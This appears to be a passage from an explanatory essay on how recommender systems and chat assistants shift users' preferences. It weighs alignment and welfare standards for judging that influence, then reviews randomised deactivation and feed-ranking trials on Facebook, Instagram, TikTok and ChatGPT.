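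Carroll and colleagues turn this idea into a rule for AI systems. Let EU_θ(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect if the tastes θ score every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ the person could come to have

The system must choose a passing policy that cannot be made better according to some tastes without becoming worse according to others. A constant feed of conspiracy theories fails because it scores far below doing nothing according to Bob's original tastes. The rule also stops Diana's AI trainer from nudging her to exercise, because her case has the same numbers as Bob's.

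The rule is stricter than requiring approval before and after, because it also excludes anything the person would reject under tastes they may never have. Suppose the recommender could show Bob a science documentary that he would enjoy and that wouldn't change his tastes. The rule forbids showing it if he would hate it as a believer, even though he isn't one and watching it wouldn't make him one.

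If both sets of Leo's tastes must approve, the rule excludes the arias. That result is hard to accept, because people often can't appreciate something before they know it well. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) objects that the rule would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That question is reasonable for a feed that turns people into conspiracy theorists, but it seems excessive for a music service that introduces them to opera.

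### The tastes someone would have had anyway

Developers could also judge a system by the tastes its users would have had without it. Unlike judging by users' earlier tastes, this allows for ordinary growth in what they like. It also gives the system no credit for tastes it has created.

But Leo would still dislike opera if he had never used the recommender, so this standard also counts his year as a loss. It gives a more plausible answer for Nadia, but only because she would have joined the running club. If she had spent the year alone and given up on people, her tastes might well have favoured the chatbot. In real life, nobody could observe which would have happened.

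For Jonas, "without the system" could mean two things. If only his assistant had never existed, he would probably have used a rival product and ended up with much the same tastes and habits, so by this comparison his assistant made little difference. In a world with no coding assistants at all, he would still take pride in solving problems himself and would judge his present year a loss. A company would prefer the first comparison, while someone studying the effect of coding assistants in general would need the second.

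Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a system may move people's tastes from a baseline, without requiring that it leave them alone. Their measure of influence at time t is

Δ(t) = d(average tastes at t under the system, average tastes at t under the baseline)

where d is a measure of distance, and the averages run over the ways things might turn out. The total of Δ(t) over the whole period must not exceed a budget B, and Δ(t) must stay below a maximum δ at every moment.

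Suppose Leo's liking for opera would stay at 2 out of 10 under the baseline, but rises by half a point a month with the recommender, reaching 8 after a year. The gap from the baseline grows from 0.5 in the first month to 6 in the twelfth, and the monthly gaps add up to 39. If his tastes then stop changing, each further month still adds 6, so any lasting change eventually exhausts a fixed budget. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the size of the gap. With δ set at 1, Leo's liking for opera could never reach 3, however gradually it grew.

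Distance also doesn't measure whether a change is good. If Nadia's wish for friends fell by half a point a month, she would use as much of the budget as Leo. A limit is still useful when nobody can tell good influence from bad, because it caps the harm. Kanwal and Tran add four other constraints. One is that the person, looking back with their final tastes, should not be too dissatisfied with what happened.

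Much then depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings, but a human tutor in education. The recommender changed Leo's tastes a great deal compared with an app that only plays what he asks for, but may have changed them hardly at all compared with an enthusiastic music teacher. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing path is already harmful, as in addiction. A system that helped a gambler stop wanting to gamble would move far from that baseline, and this would count against it under the limit. They leave open the choice of baseline, the size of the budget and the measure of distance.

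### Eight targets for training

Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets that developers could give a system whose actions may change its user's tastes:

| Target | What scores each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's tastes at that moment | Rewards making tastes easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The user's tastes at the end | Gives free rein to influence |
| Initial reward | The user's tastes at the start | Can lock tastes in or make the user miserable |
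| Natural shifts reward | The tastes the user would have had if the system did nothing | Ignores improvements the system could bring about |
| Constrained real-time reward | Tastes at that moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often leaves only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Tastes at that moment, looking only one step ahead | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
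| Privileged reward | One set of tastes that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set of tastes the user could have | Often leaves only doing nothing |

They find that each target risks either unwanted influence or excessive caution. Their small invented examples, like Bob's and Derek's, show that each target can fail but not how often it would in practice, so some of the failures might be rare for a particular product. But the examples assume that the developers already know exactly what the user's tastes are and how they change, so better data would not remove the problem.

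Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either add only unambiguous value, and risk doing very little, or decide for themselves which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose tastes should count.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

None of these targets directly asks people how they would like to change. According to Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, no analysis of what caused a change can distinguish a welcome one from an unwelcome one without this information. They separate three kinds of preference about preferences:

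- **About a present taste.** Jonas prefers coding with his assistant but wishes he didn't.
- **About a future taste.** One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on the dishes. Leo felt this way about opera.
- **About how tastes change.** Someone might be glad to develop a taste through study but object to acquiring the same taste through manipulation.

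This standard gives the most natural answer for Leo because it explains why the change was good for him even though he disliked opera at the time. It also explains what Jonas has lost without requiring him to stop using the assistant. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. The system would have to predict the change well enough to describe it, and users would have to answer before they knew what the new taste was like.

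The standard is less useful in Nadia's case, because in January she would have hated to become someone who doesn't want friends, but by December she no longer minds. Ashton and Franklin think that preferences about preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. For example, a nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But they also warn that a recommender could learn to change people's preferences about their preferences first, and then change their tastes with their apparent consent.

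Even a stable wish may not be a good guide. Suppose Nadia had come out of a painful friendship wishing she didn't need people. The chatbot would have given her the change she wanted, but many would still doubt that it was good for her.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, raise a further objection to asking people which of their choices should count. Suppose someone plans to eat fruit tomorrow but picks cake when tomorrow comes. If we ask them in advance which choice should count, they answer at a distance from the cake, just as they did when they planned to eat fruit, so their answer can't show whether a distant view is better than one taken in the moment. Asking them which answer should count doesn't help, because we could ask the same question about their reply, with no natural place to stop.

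### Discarding choices made under suspect conditions

Bernheim and Rangel would rather rely on people's ordinary choices and leave out the unreliable ones. On their criterion, x is better than y for someone if that person never chooses y when x is available. They accept that there may be no answer when choices conflict. In January Leo would choose pop over opera, and in December he would choose opera over pop, so on this criterion neither is better for him. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) also notes that this demanding criterion can leave options unranked, and shows that a detailed model of how people's attention goes wrong can sometimes rank them.

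We can reach a verdict on Leo only by discarding one of his choices. Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice that rests on a misunderstanding, including a wrong prediction of its consequences, as in Bernheim's example of Norma and the fruit boxes. They mention American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and get hit by cars coming from the right. Nobody would conclude that these visitors wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel would also discard the choices that addicts make around drug-related cues, citing evidence that repeated use makes the brain's reward forecasts malfunction around such cues.

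This seems to work for Leo, whose January choice rested on a false prediction that opera would always bore him. But Nadia also failed to predict in January how much she would come to like the chatbot. If that is enough to discard her January choice, only her later choices remain, and in those she prefers the chatbot. The method therefore tends to favour people's later tastes whenever they couldn't foresee the change. The result would differ if the chatbot had convinced her that nobody in the city would want to know her, because her later choices would then rest on a false belief.

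Going by the choice someone makes most often would not help. Bernheim and Rangel point out that there are many ways to count choices, and that people may choose best in a situation that rarely arises. For anything people use daily, counting would favour whatever they are used to.

Someone must therefore decide which conditions are suspect. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that this decision always relies on values from outside the person's preferences. For example, excluding choices made without full information requires defining full information. They make the same objection to using preferences about preferences.

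Bernheim and Rangel's best answer is that their test is narrow and open to inspection. They check only whether someone misunderstood their options, not whether they wanted the right things, and anyone who disagrees with excluding a choice can check how much the result depends on it. They would settle disputes with evidence from psychology and neuroscience. This evidence can show that someone failed to take in information, but it can't directly measure what is good for them. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) points out that high activity in the striatum, a brain region involved in reward, reflects value signals that vary with context and is not a direct measure of welfare. Their answer is convincing for the pedestrians, but less so for Nadia if she fully understands her options and now wants different things.

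### Outcomes that count whatever people want

The remaining standard sets tastes aside and judges the change by its effects on things such as health, skill and friendship. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) defends a broad version in which a system's value is how much it adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. One of her reasons is that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create.

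This standard is easiest to apply to Nadia, who has fewer friends than she would have had. It gives much less basis for judging Leo's change, because his health, skills and friendships are about the same as before, and opera has become one of the great pleasures of his life. One could add appreciation of great music to the list, but someone would then have to decide whether opera is greater than pop. For Jonas, the answer depends on whether debugging unaided is a skill worth having for its own sake or has become more like long division, which few people miss.

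### The charge of paternalism

The objection to this standard is strongest when it conflicts with all the others. Suppose Viktor has always preferred his own company. He takes up a companion chatbot because he wants conversation that makes no demands, and he sees even less of other people. A year later he is glad of it, he would have had the same tastes without it, and he likes being the sort of person who lives this way. The year was good for him by the other five standards, but if friendship is on the list, it may still count as a loss by this one. It is hard to see what authority anyone has to overrule him about his own life.

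Von Weizsäcker would object on behalf of a free society. He compares people's choices to votes, which count whatever caused them, and extends the comparison to an imaginary "decision box" in which people can do what they want without interference from others. Privacy rules, property rights and fair legal procedures help protect this box. If outsiders could set a choice aside because of its causes, hardly any choice would be safe, since upbringing, friends and advertising influence nearly everything people want.

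In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (2005), the economist Robert Sugden defends respecting people's preferences even when they haven't thought them through. He goes further in *The value of opportunities over time when preferences are unstable* (2007), arguing that the opportunity to make a series of reasonable choices has value even if those choices lead to a clear loss. For example, someone might pay £1 to swap a ticket to Berlin for one to Paris, change their mind, and pay another £1 to swap back, ending up with the same ticket and £2 less.

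Paternalism is also a practical worry. A company that adopted an approved list of outcomes could try to improve its users' tastes with the same techniques it now uses to keep them watching. It might move Maya from comedy to choral singing, and she might thank it afterwards, just as she would if it had moved her the other way.

The main reply is that judging how well someone's life is going does not give anyone permission to interfere with it. A doctor can conclude that smoking has harmed a patient without wanting to ban cigarettes. Sugden's traveller was right to value the freedom to swap tickets, and also lost £2. Von Weizsäcker's decision box protects Nadia's right to talk to the chatbot, but doesn't show that the chatbot has been good for her. When a company defends its product by pointing out that people are free to leave, it shows that it respects their choices without showing that the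 product has benefited them.

A feed influences people even if its designers decline to judge outcomes, because something has to come first. Designers who rank by predicted engagement have still chosen a standard. Letting users choose the ranking themselves would give them more control, but their choice would still reflect tastes that the feed may have shaped.

None of this fully resolves Viktor's case. A better response is to follow Sen and Nussbaum and measure what people are able to do instead of what they do. By this measure, Viktor has lost little if he could still make friends should he want to. Jonas has lost the ability to debug a long program alone, though he may now be able to build things he couldn't build before. Someone still has to decide which abilities matter and how to weigh them. Edelman and colleagues hope to avoid imposing a single view of the good life by specifying only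 what kind of thing can count as a value, much as a grammar limits how people can form sentences but leaves them free to choose what to say. But they would exclude addictions and passing fads, and people would disagree about whether Nadia's attachment was an addiction.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant instead of trying to satisfy its user's preferences. The people affected would negotiate those standards. A music service that followed the standards of a good teacher could play Leo an aria, and a chatbot that followed the standards of a good companion could not discourage Nadia from joining the running club. People could agree on these standards even if they disagreed about whether Nadia's year went well. But the standards only govern how a system behaves,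 so a company that followed them would still have to find out what happened to its users.

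## Randomised tests of social media feeds

Deactivation trials can show how people get on without a service, which clicks, return visits and most ratings can't do because they come from people who are still using it. Researchers randomly assign some participants to stop using the service while the rest carry on. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so researchers can attribute later differences in mood or daily life to stopping.

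### What removing a service estimates

A deactivation trial estimates only how a few weeks off a platform affect people who are willing to leave for the payment offered, while nearly everyone else stays and participants keep their other apps. But someone who asks whether a platform is good for its users usually wants to compare their lives with what they would have been if they had never joined. The two comparisons can give different answers if using the platform has changed people's tastes.

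As Ben's case showed, a trial that ends before tastes return can mistake withdrawal for loss. Suppose leaving will eventually improve someone's mood by G, but at first costs them L because they are used to the platform, and this cost gradually fades. After t weeks, the trial measures an effect of

G − L·e^(−t/τ)

where a larger τ means that tastes take longer to return. Let G be 0.2 standard deviations and L be 0.3. If τ is three weeks, the measured effect is −0.01 after one week, 0.12 after four weeks and 0.16 after six. A researcher who stopped after a week would conclude that leaving makes no difference. If τ is twelve weeks, even a six-week trial finds an effect of only 0.02.

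Nobody knows τ for social media, and it probably varies a lot between people. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, a few weeks of lower use still reduced people's use over a month later, which suggests that a four-week trial may be too short. A short trial can also overstate the benefit of a break from a platform, because the break might feel refreshing at first and the improvement might then wear off.

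Trials that pay people to leave a platform exclude anyone who asks for more than the researchers can afford. Some of these users may get a great deal out of the platform, while others may dread an evening without it. Both kinds of user can ask for the same payment, so researchers can't tell from the price which kind they have left out. They therefore can't assume that the excluded users would have gained either more or less from leaving than the people in the trial.

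### Paying people to leave Facebook in 2018

In the best-known trial of this kind, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They measured both how much money people required to deactivate and how deactivating affected them. About 1.9 million people saw the recruitment advertisements on Facebook, and 2,897 reached random assignment.

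Participants first stated their willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which they would leave Facebook for four weeks. The researchers then made each person an offer that did not depend on their answer. Anyone offered at least what they had asked for received the money and had to leave. These rules give participants a reason to answer honestly. Someone who needs $100 to leave but asks for $150 will miss out if the offer is $120, and if they ask for only $50, they may have to leave for $60.

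The median participant asked for $100 and the average was about $180, because some people asked for far more. To measure the effects of leaving, the researchers looked only at people who had asked for less than $102, and compared those randomly offered $102 with the rest. About two fifths of participants had asked for more, so the trial did not measure how leaving would have affected them.

Those who left gained about an hour a day. They spent less time online overall and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news, but their political views became less polarised. Their subjective well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, based on survey questions on topics including happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety.

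People who had wanted up to $102 to leave Facebook felt slightly better without it. They may have mispredicted how they would feel, but people can also have good reasons to pay for something that doesn't improve their mood. Those who left knew less about the news, and some may have missed hearing from distant relatives. A hedonist would conclude that leaving did these users a little good. A desire theorist could reply that the users cared about more than their mood. On an objective list theory, the extra time with friends counts in favour of leaving and the lost knowledge counts against it.

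#### What happened when the payments stopped

Most participants returned to Facebook after the four weeks but used it less than before. Several weeks later, they were still using it over a fifth less than people who had never left. The payment they required to give up Facebook for another four weeks had also fallen, by up to about 14%. Allcott and colleagues conclude that traditional measures may overstate consumer surplus because those measures rely on valuations by people who are used to having the service.

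Which of the two valuations is more accurate depends on why they differ. The leavers may have learned that life without Facebook was easier than they expected. In that case only their beliefs changed, and Bernheim would defer to the later, better-informed choice. But their tastes may have changed too. Von Weizsäcker would expect them to value Facebook less after a month away even if it had been doing them a lot of good.

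If most of the original $100 had reflected a habit that faded within four weeks, the valuation should have dropped by much more than 14%. Either habit accounted for only a small part of what people asked for, or four weeks was too short for it to fade, in which case the improvement in well-being might have continued to grow. The trial's results are consistent with both explanations, which have opposite implications for Facebook.

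The gain in well-being is harder to explain by changing tastes. Withdrawal would have made participants who left feel worse during the trial, so it would have reduced any measured benefit of leaving.

### The larger trials before the 2020 election

Two of the same researchers later helped run much larger trials with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the weeks before the 2020 presidential election. All had used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day and agreed to leave it for $25 a week.

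The researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and paid everyone else $25 to stay off it for only the first week. Both groups knew that they were in a study about leaving social media. The shared first week reduces the problem of early withdrawal, especially since the final survey asked how people had felt over the past four weeks. It also means that the trials estimate the effect of five additional weeks away, not of leaving as such.

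Participants said how much of the time they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into one index. On any given day of the five weeks, 15% to 20% of the participants who were paid to stay away used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group. The researchers corrected for this to estimate the effect of staying away completely.

| | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
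|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 standard deviations | 0.041 standard deviations |
| New position of a user who started at the 50th percentile | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |
| Size relative to the average psychological intervention | 22% | 15% |
| Fall in time on the platform's app | 37 minutes a day | 20 minutes a day |
| Fall in time on all apps | 9 minutes a day | No significant change |

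These effects are small. Averaged over the two platforms and three emotions, they are equivalent to about four people in a hundred saying that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The effect of leaving Facebook is clearly distinguishable from zero. The Instagram effect was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they had tested.

The last two rows of the table affect how to interpret the first. Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that people who left Facebook moved about three quarters of the time they had spent on it to other apps, and people who left Instagram moved all of it. The 2018 participants had reported a bigger shift to offline activities, but they were relying on memory. People who left Instagram in 2020 mostly looked at something else on the same phone, so the trial compares Instagram with apps such as TikTok and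 YouTube. The result could have been no effect even if all of these apps made people equally unhappy.

The trials may understate the effect on mood. The survey opened on the day people got their accounts back and stayed open for two weeks, so those who answered late were partly describing life with the platform again. Six weeks may also be too short for tastes to return. But the effect might be smaller in a quieter season, because the run-up to the election was stressful and leaving offset more than half of the worsening in mood that the control group reported over that period. Allcott and colleagues did not find significantly larger effects among people who were more engaged in politics, which is some evidence against this explanation.

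#### Who took part and who gained most

Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users. Of these, 673,388 clicked on the invitation, and 43,249 agreed to the terms and completed the first survey. Fewer than 1% of the people invited finished the study. Most of this loss came from people who ignored the invitation, which is common in online research and may have little to do with how attached they were to Facebook. The $25 limit is more worrying because it excluded people according to how much they valued the platform. The researchers reweighted the sample to resemble users in general on observable characteristics, such as education and past use, but they could not reweight it for attachment.

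The effects of leaving Facebook did not differ significantly between heavy and light users. If every minute on the site did the same harm, heavy users should have gained more, because they gave up more minutes. But heavy users may find it harder to adjust, which could offset some of their gain during a short trial.

Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations after leaving Instagram, and no other group showed a clear effect. People over 35 gained more from leaving Facebook than younger users did. These comparisons were not planned in advance, so they are better treated as leads for further trials than as established differences.

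Seven earlier trials, lasting one to four weeks, had found an average improvement of 0.11 standard deviations, almost twice the new figure for Facebook. They were much smaller, with between 130 and 1,955 participants, and small trials are more likely to attract attention when they happen to find large effects. The 2025 study also shows why random assignment is worth the expense. When the researchers analysed their own data without it, by comparing heavier and lighter users or following the same people over time, the estimates were off in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

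### Project Mercury and the problem of expectations

Meta also ran its own deactivation study, Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020. The study became public through filings in a lawsuit by US school districts against Meta and other social media companies. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), internal documents reported that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. An earlier version of the same news report, in The Jakarta Post (2025), says the study also covered Instagram.

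The filings allege that Meta then called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. Firstpost quotes an employee who disagreed and insisted that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Fast Company reports that the school districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress about what it knew.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, gave a different account. He said Mercury was a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome expectation effects, in which people feel better because they believe they will. In the statement reported by LegalReader, he said the study ended because these efforts had failed.

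Stone's objection is serious, and it applies to every trial described so far, because participants know when they have left Facebook. Someone who has read for years that social media makes people miserable may report feeling better after a week away, however the platform affected them. Paying the control group to leave for a week, as the 2025 study did, helps a little, but the people who stayed away for six weeks still knew they had. The objection does not show that the real effect is zero, though. Researchers could learn more from outcomes that expectations are less likely to change, such as sleep recorded by a device or how often participants met friends.

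Mercury adds little to the evidence about Facebook's effects, because the published trials are much better documented and found effects in the same direction. The dispute matters more for how far one can trust what companies publish. If a company runs several trials and releases only the ones it likes, the public evidence will be misleading even if each published trial is sound. The agreement behind the 2025 study prevented this by giving the independent academics the final say over the analysis and the text, and by not allowing Meta to block publication.

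### Why individual valuations mislead when everyone is on the platform

In all of these trials, only a tiny share of the platform's users left, and their friends kept posting. The price people ask for leaving therefore includes compensation for being left out while others stay. This can make a platform look valuable even to people who wish it didn't exist.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and three co-authors asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed. They also asked how much the students would value a deactivation that included both them and the other students, and gave them a financial reason to answer honestly. On average, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if the others stayed. But they would have paid $28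 for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

The TikTok figures fit together if we give a value of zero to four weeks in which nobody on campus uses the app:

| | Other students use TikTok | Nobody uses TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| The student uses TikTok | −$28 | |
| The student does not | −$87 | $0 |

Compared with a world without TikTok, the average student values using the app at −$28 and being left out while others use it at −$87. The $59 difference is what she asks for to give it up alone. By her own ranking, TikTok makes her worse off, because she would pay $28 for nobody to have it. An economist who treated the $59 as her benefit from the app would wrongly conclude that it makes her better off. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that 64% of TikTok's active users and 48% of Instagram's would, by their own ranking, be better off if the platform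 did not exist.

This can happen without anyone's tastes changing. Ben's evenings without the assistant got worse because he had grown used to it, whereas the student's evenings without TikTok got worse because her friends had moved their conversations there. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so more data on individual choices would not reveal the problem, but asking people about a world in which everybody leaves can reveal it.

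The answers to that question should be read with some caution. Most of these students had used social media for years and had to imagine a campus without it, so they may have pictured more parties and conversations than they would have had. Students also differ from older users, who may depend on a platform to keep in touch with family abroad. The averages also hide disagreement, since more than a third of TikTok users were better off with the app by the same measure and would lose something valuable if it closed.

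Individual deactivation trials share the limitation. A person who leaves alone loses touch with friends who stay, which would not happen if everyone left, but can still hear news from those friends and go to the parties they organise. The small gains in the Facebook trials could therefore understate or overstate the effect of everyone leaving.

Evidence from a platform's arrival can help because it avoids both problems. Allcott and colleagues compare their results with those of Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, who studied Facebook's spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005. Whole campuses gained access together, at different dates, and students had no Facebook habit to break. Their mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived. This decline is close in size to the gains that people reported on leaving Facebook more than a decade later, and withdrawal cannot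 explain it. But the colleges did not get access at random, and Facebook had no news feed in 2004, so the finding concerns a social network and offers little evidence about the effects of ranking posts.

### Changing the ranking instead of removing the feed

Researchers can study ranking by leaving people on a platform and changing what they see. Participants then don't go through withdrawal, and researchers don't have to pay them to quit. Participants also don't need to know which version they have, which makes Stone's objection much weaker. In the X experiment, however, participants knew whether they were using the algorithmic feed or the chronological one.

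*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds and sent the posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared on screen. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them unchanged after the same delay, so slower loading could not explain any difference between the groups.

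The researchers chose two of the rankings themselves and selected three through a competition. All five aimed to show more of what they call prosocial content:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved posts and comments higher if a classifier detected qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also moved insults and moral outrage lower.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced some political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took positions that people would not expect of them.
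- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 credible news organisations, matched to each user's interests.

These are the main results for the five rankings taken together, compared with the platforms' own ranking:

| Outcome | Effect of the alternative rankings |
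|---|---|
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.2 minutes a day |
| Reported experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Well-being | No significant effect |
| Hostility between supporters of the two parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| News knowledge | No significant effect |

The researchers measured people's experiences by combining answers to four questions. Two were about whether people had made a meaningful connection or learned something useful on the platform in the past two weeks, and two were about whether they had seen something that affected them badly or that they considered bad for the world. The researchers measured well-being separately, with a standard questionnaire on whether people had felt cheerful, calm, active and rested and had found their days interesting.

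#### What the trial separates

The changes are small, but they differ in direction, which is useful for judging engagement metrics. The same set of rankings increased time spent by about 19 seconds a day on X and reduced it by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook. A company that treated time as a measure of benefit would have to conclude that the rankings were good for people on X and bad for people on Facebook. That is possible, since the three feeds differ, but the surveys showed no improvement in well-being alongside the extra time on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in its summary of the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that it does not know why the platforms differ.

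The measure of experiences pools all three platforms, and people spent less time on two of them, so the figures above don't establish that people spent longer on X while enjoying it less. They do show that measures of reported experience and well-being can give different results. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, with no detectable change in how they felt in general. A company that tracked only its users' experiences on its own service would have seen a decline, while the broader questionnaire found no detectable change.

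Most of the decline came from Add News (−0.068 standard deviations) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news may be unpleasant to read, and that these rankings may have pushed out posts that people valued. Add News was also one of the two rankings that clearly reduced hostility between the parties. The other (Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic) had no significant effect on experiences, so making a feed less divisive need not make it worse to use.

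Less hostility may be good for a country without being good for the person scrolling. A platform that adopted Add News to reduce hostility would give its users a slightly worse feed for the benefit of others. That might well be justified, but it is a different goal from serving those users' welfare, and researchers should report effects on hostility and on user welfare separately.

#### What a desktop trial cannot show

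The extension worked only in desktop browsers, and most people look at social media mainly on their phones. The researchers recruited people who said that at least 30% of their social media use was on a desktop computer, but the rest of their scrolling was unaffected. Suppose a ranking would raise well-being by 0.05 standard deviations if it applied everywhere, and participants do 40% of their scrolling on desktop. If the effect is proportional to exposure, the measured effect would be about 0.02, which is smaller than the change in hostility that the trial could only just detect. Finding no effect on well-being is therefore weak evidence that ranking doesn't affect it.

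The result also applies only to these five rankings. The researchers designed four of them to reduce political hostility and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. A ranking built to help people sleep or see their friends might do more for well-being. Both groups had a ranked feed throughout, so the trial did not test whether people would be better off without any feed.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, a little over half kept it for a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. Dropout rates were similar across groups, which helps keep the groups comparable, but the people who stayed may have been unusually patient or interested in research.

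Six months is long for a trial of this kind. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that users adjust to a change in ranking within about three months, so the results probably reflect how people behave after the novelty has worn off. A longer trial might find further effects if tastes shift slowly. Years of the platforms' own rankings had presumably also shaped the tastes of the people in the six-month trial, who may have reported worse experiences partly because the new feed didn't suit those tastes. People whose tastes had formed on the new feed might have disliked switching to the usual one just as much.

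A trial that changes only some users' feeds can't measure what would happen if a platform changed everyone's. Journalists and politicians might write differently if constructive posts reached more readers, and users would see posts from friends whose own feeds had changed. Stray and colleagues expect these effects to reduce hostility further. Some members of the team are now building open-source recommenders for Bluesky, which would let people use such feeds outside an experiment and wherever they read Bluesky. But if people choose their own feed, researchers will again have to work out whether the feed changed its users or attracted different ones.

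## Randomised tests of chat assistants

Someone who gives up ChatGPT can switch to another assistant, so a trial that removes access to assistants has to block all of them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with a browser extension that blocked 36 AI service addresses. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop using AI.

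### Two weeks without AI

Between May and July 2026, about half of the participants, chosen at random, stopped using assistants for fourteen days. The others stopped for one day, so that both groups were in a study about giving up AI. Few participants used ChatGPT for company. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection.

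| Outcome | Fourteen days off, compared with one day |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 standard deviations |
| Sense of social support | +0.10 standard deviations |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 standard deviations |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | No significant difference (+0.14) |
| Emotional state and general well-being | No significant difference |
| Time spent working | No significant difference (−0.05) |
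| Loneliness two weeks after use resumed | −0.16 standard deviations |

A fall of 0.10 standard deviations would move someone from the median to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. In daily surveys, the people without AI also reported talking to more people than the control group did, and the gap widened over the two weeks.

Only about 8% of participants described turning to other people when they would normally have asked an assistant, such as by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Participants were as likely to report little or no change in their social lives (42%) as an improvement. An exploratory analysis suggests that more time with people, and more satisfying time, accounts for part of the fall in loneliness. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the study did not randomly assign participants to see their friends.

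Ben's friendships suffered because he went to his assistant for company. Zhao and colleagues' participants mostly wanted recipes, drafts and answers, and may have lost some human company as a side effect. This could happen without any change in what people want. Asking the assistant is quicker each time than ringing a sister, and the person may not notice that they now ring her less.

The non-significant results do not rule out real effects. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed an effect on emotional state as small as the 0.06 improvement in mood from leaving Facebook. The estimate for working time is also imprecise enough to allow a fall of about 0.2 standard deviations. More importantly, it measures hours worked, not how much people got done. If someone worked the same eight hours without an assistant but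 finished half as much, the trial would miss what may be the main benefit of having one.

It is unclear why loneliness was still lower two weeks after people got their assistants back. They reported using AI less than the control group, but the difference was not significant among those who shared their ChatGPT records. Perhaps they had restarted friendships and kept them up. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, though they had not at the end of the fortnight without assistants. The strain of adjusting may have hidden a benefit, or people may feel most capable when they have an assistant again and know they can manage without it.

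### Account age and daily use

When people took a break from ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among those who had been using it for longer, but the fall was unrelated to how much time they had been spending on it each day. If that is right, a company could not use daily minutes to identify which users would become less lonely by taking a break, and if it worried only about its heaviest users, it would miss others who would benefit.

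Account age is closer to what a retention metric records. When people stopped using the assistant, loneliness fell most among those who had used it for years. OpenAI treats people coming back as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, which would make these long-standing users its clearest successes. But their staying is poor evidence of how the assistant affects their loneliness. It may still be good for them overall, since they may also get the most help from it.

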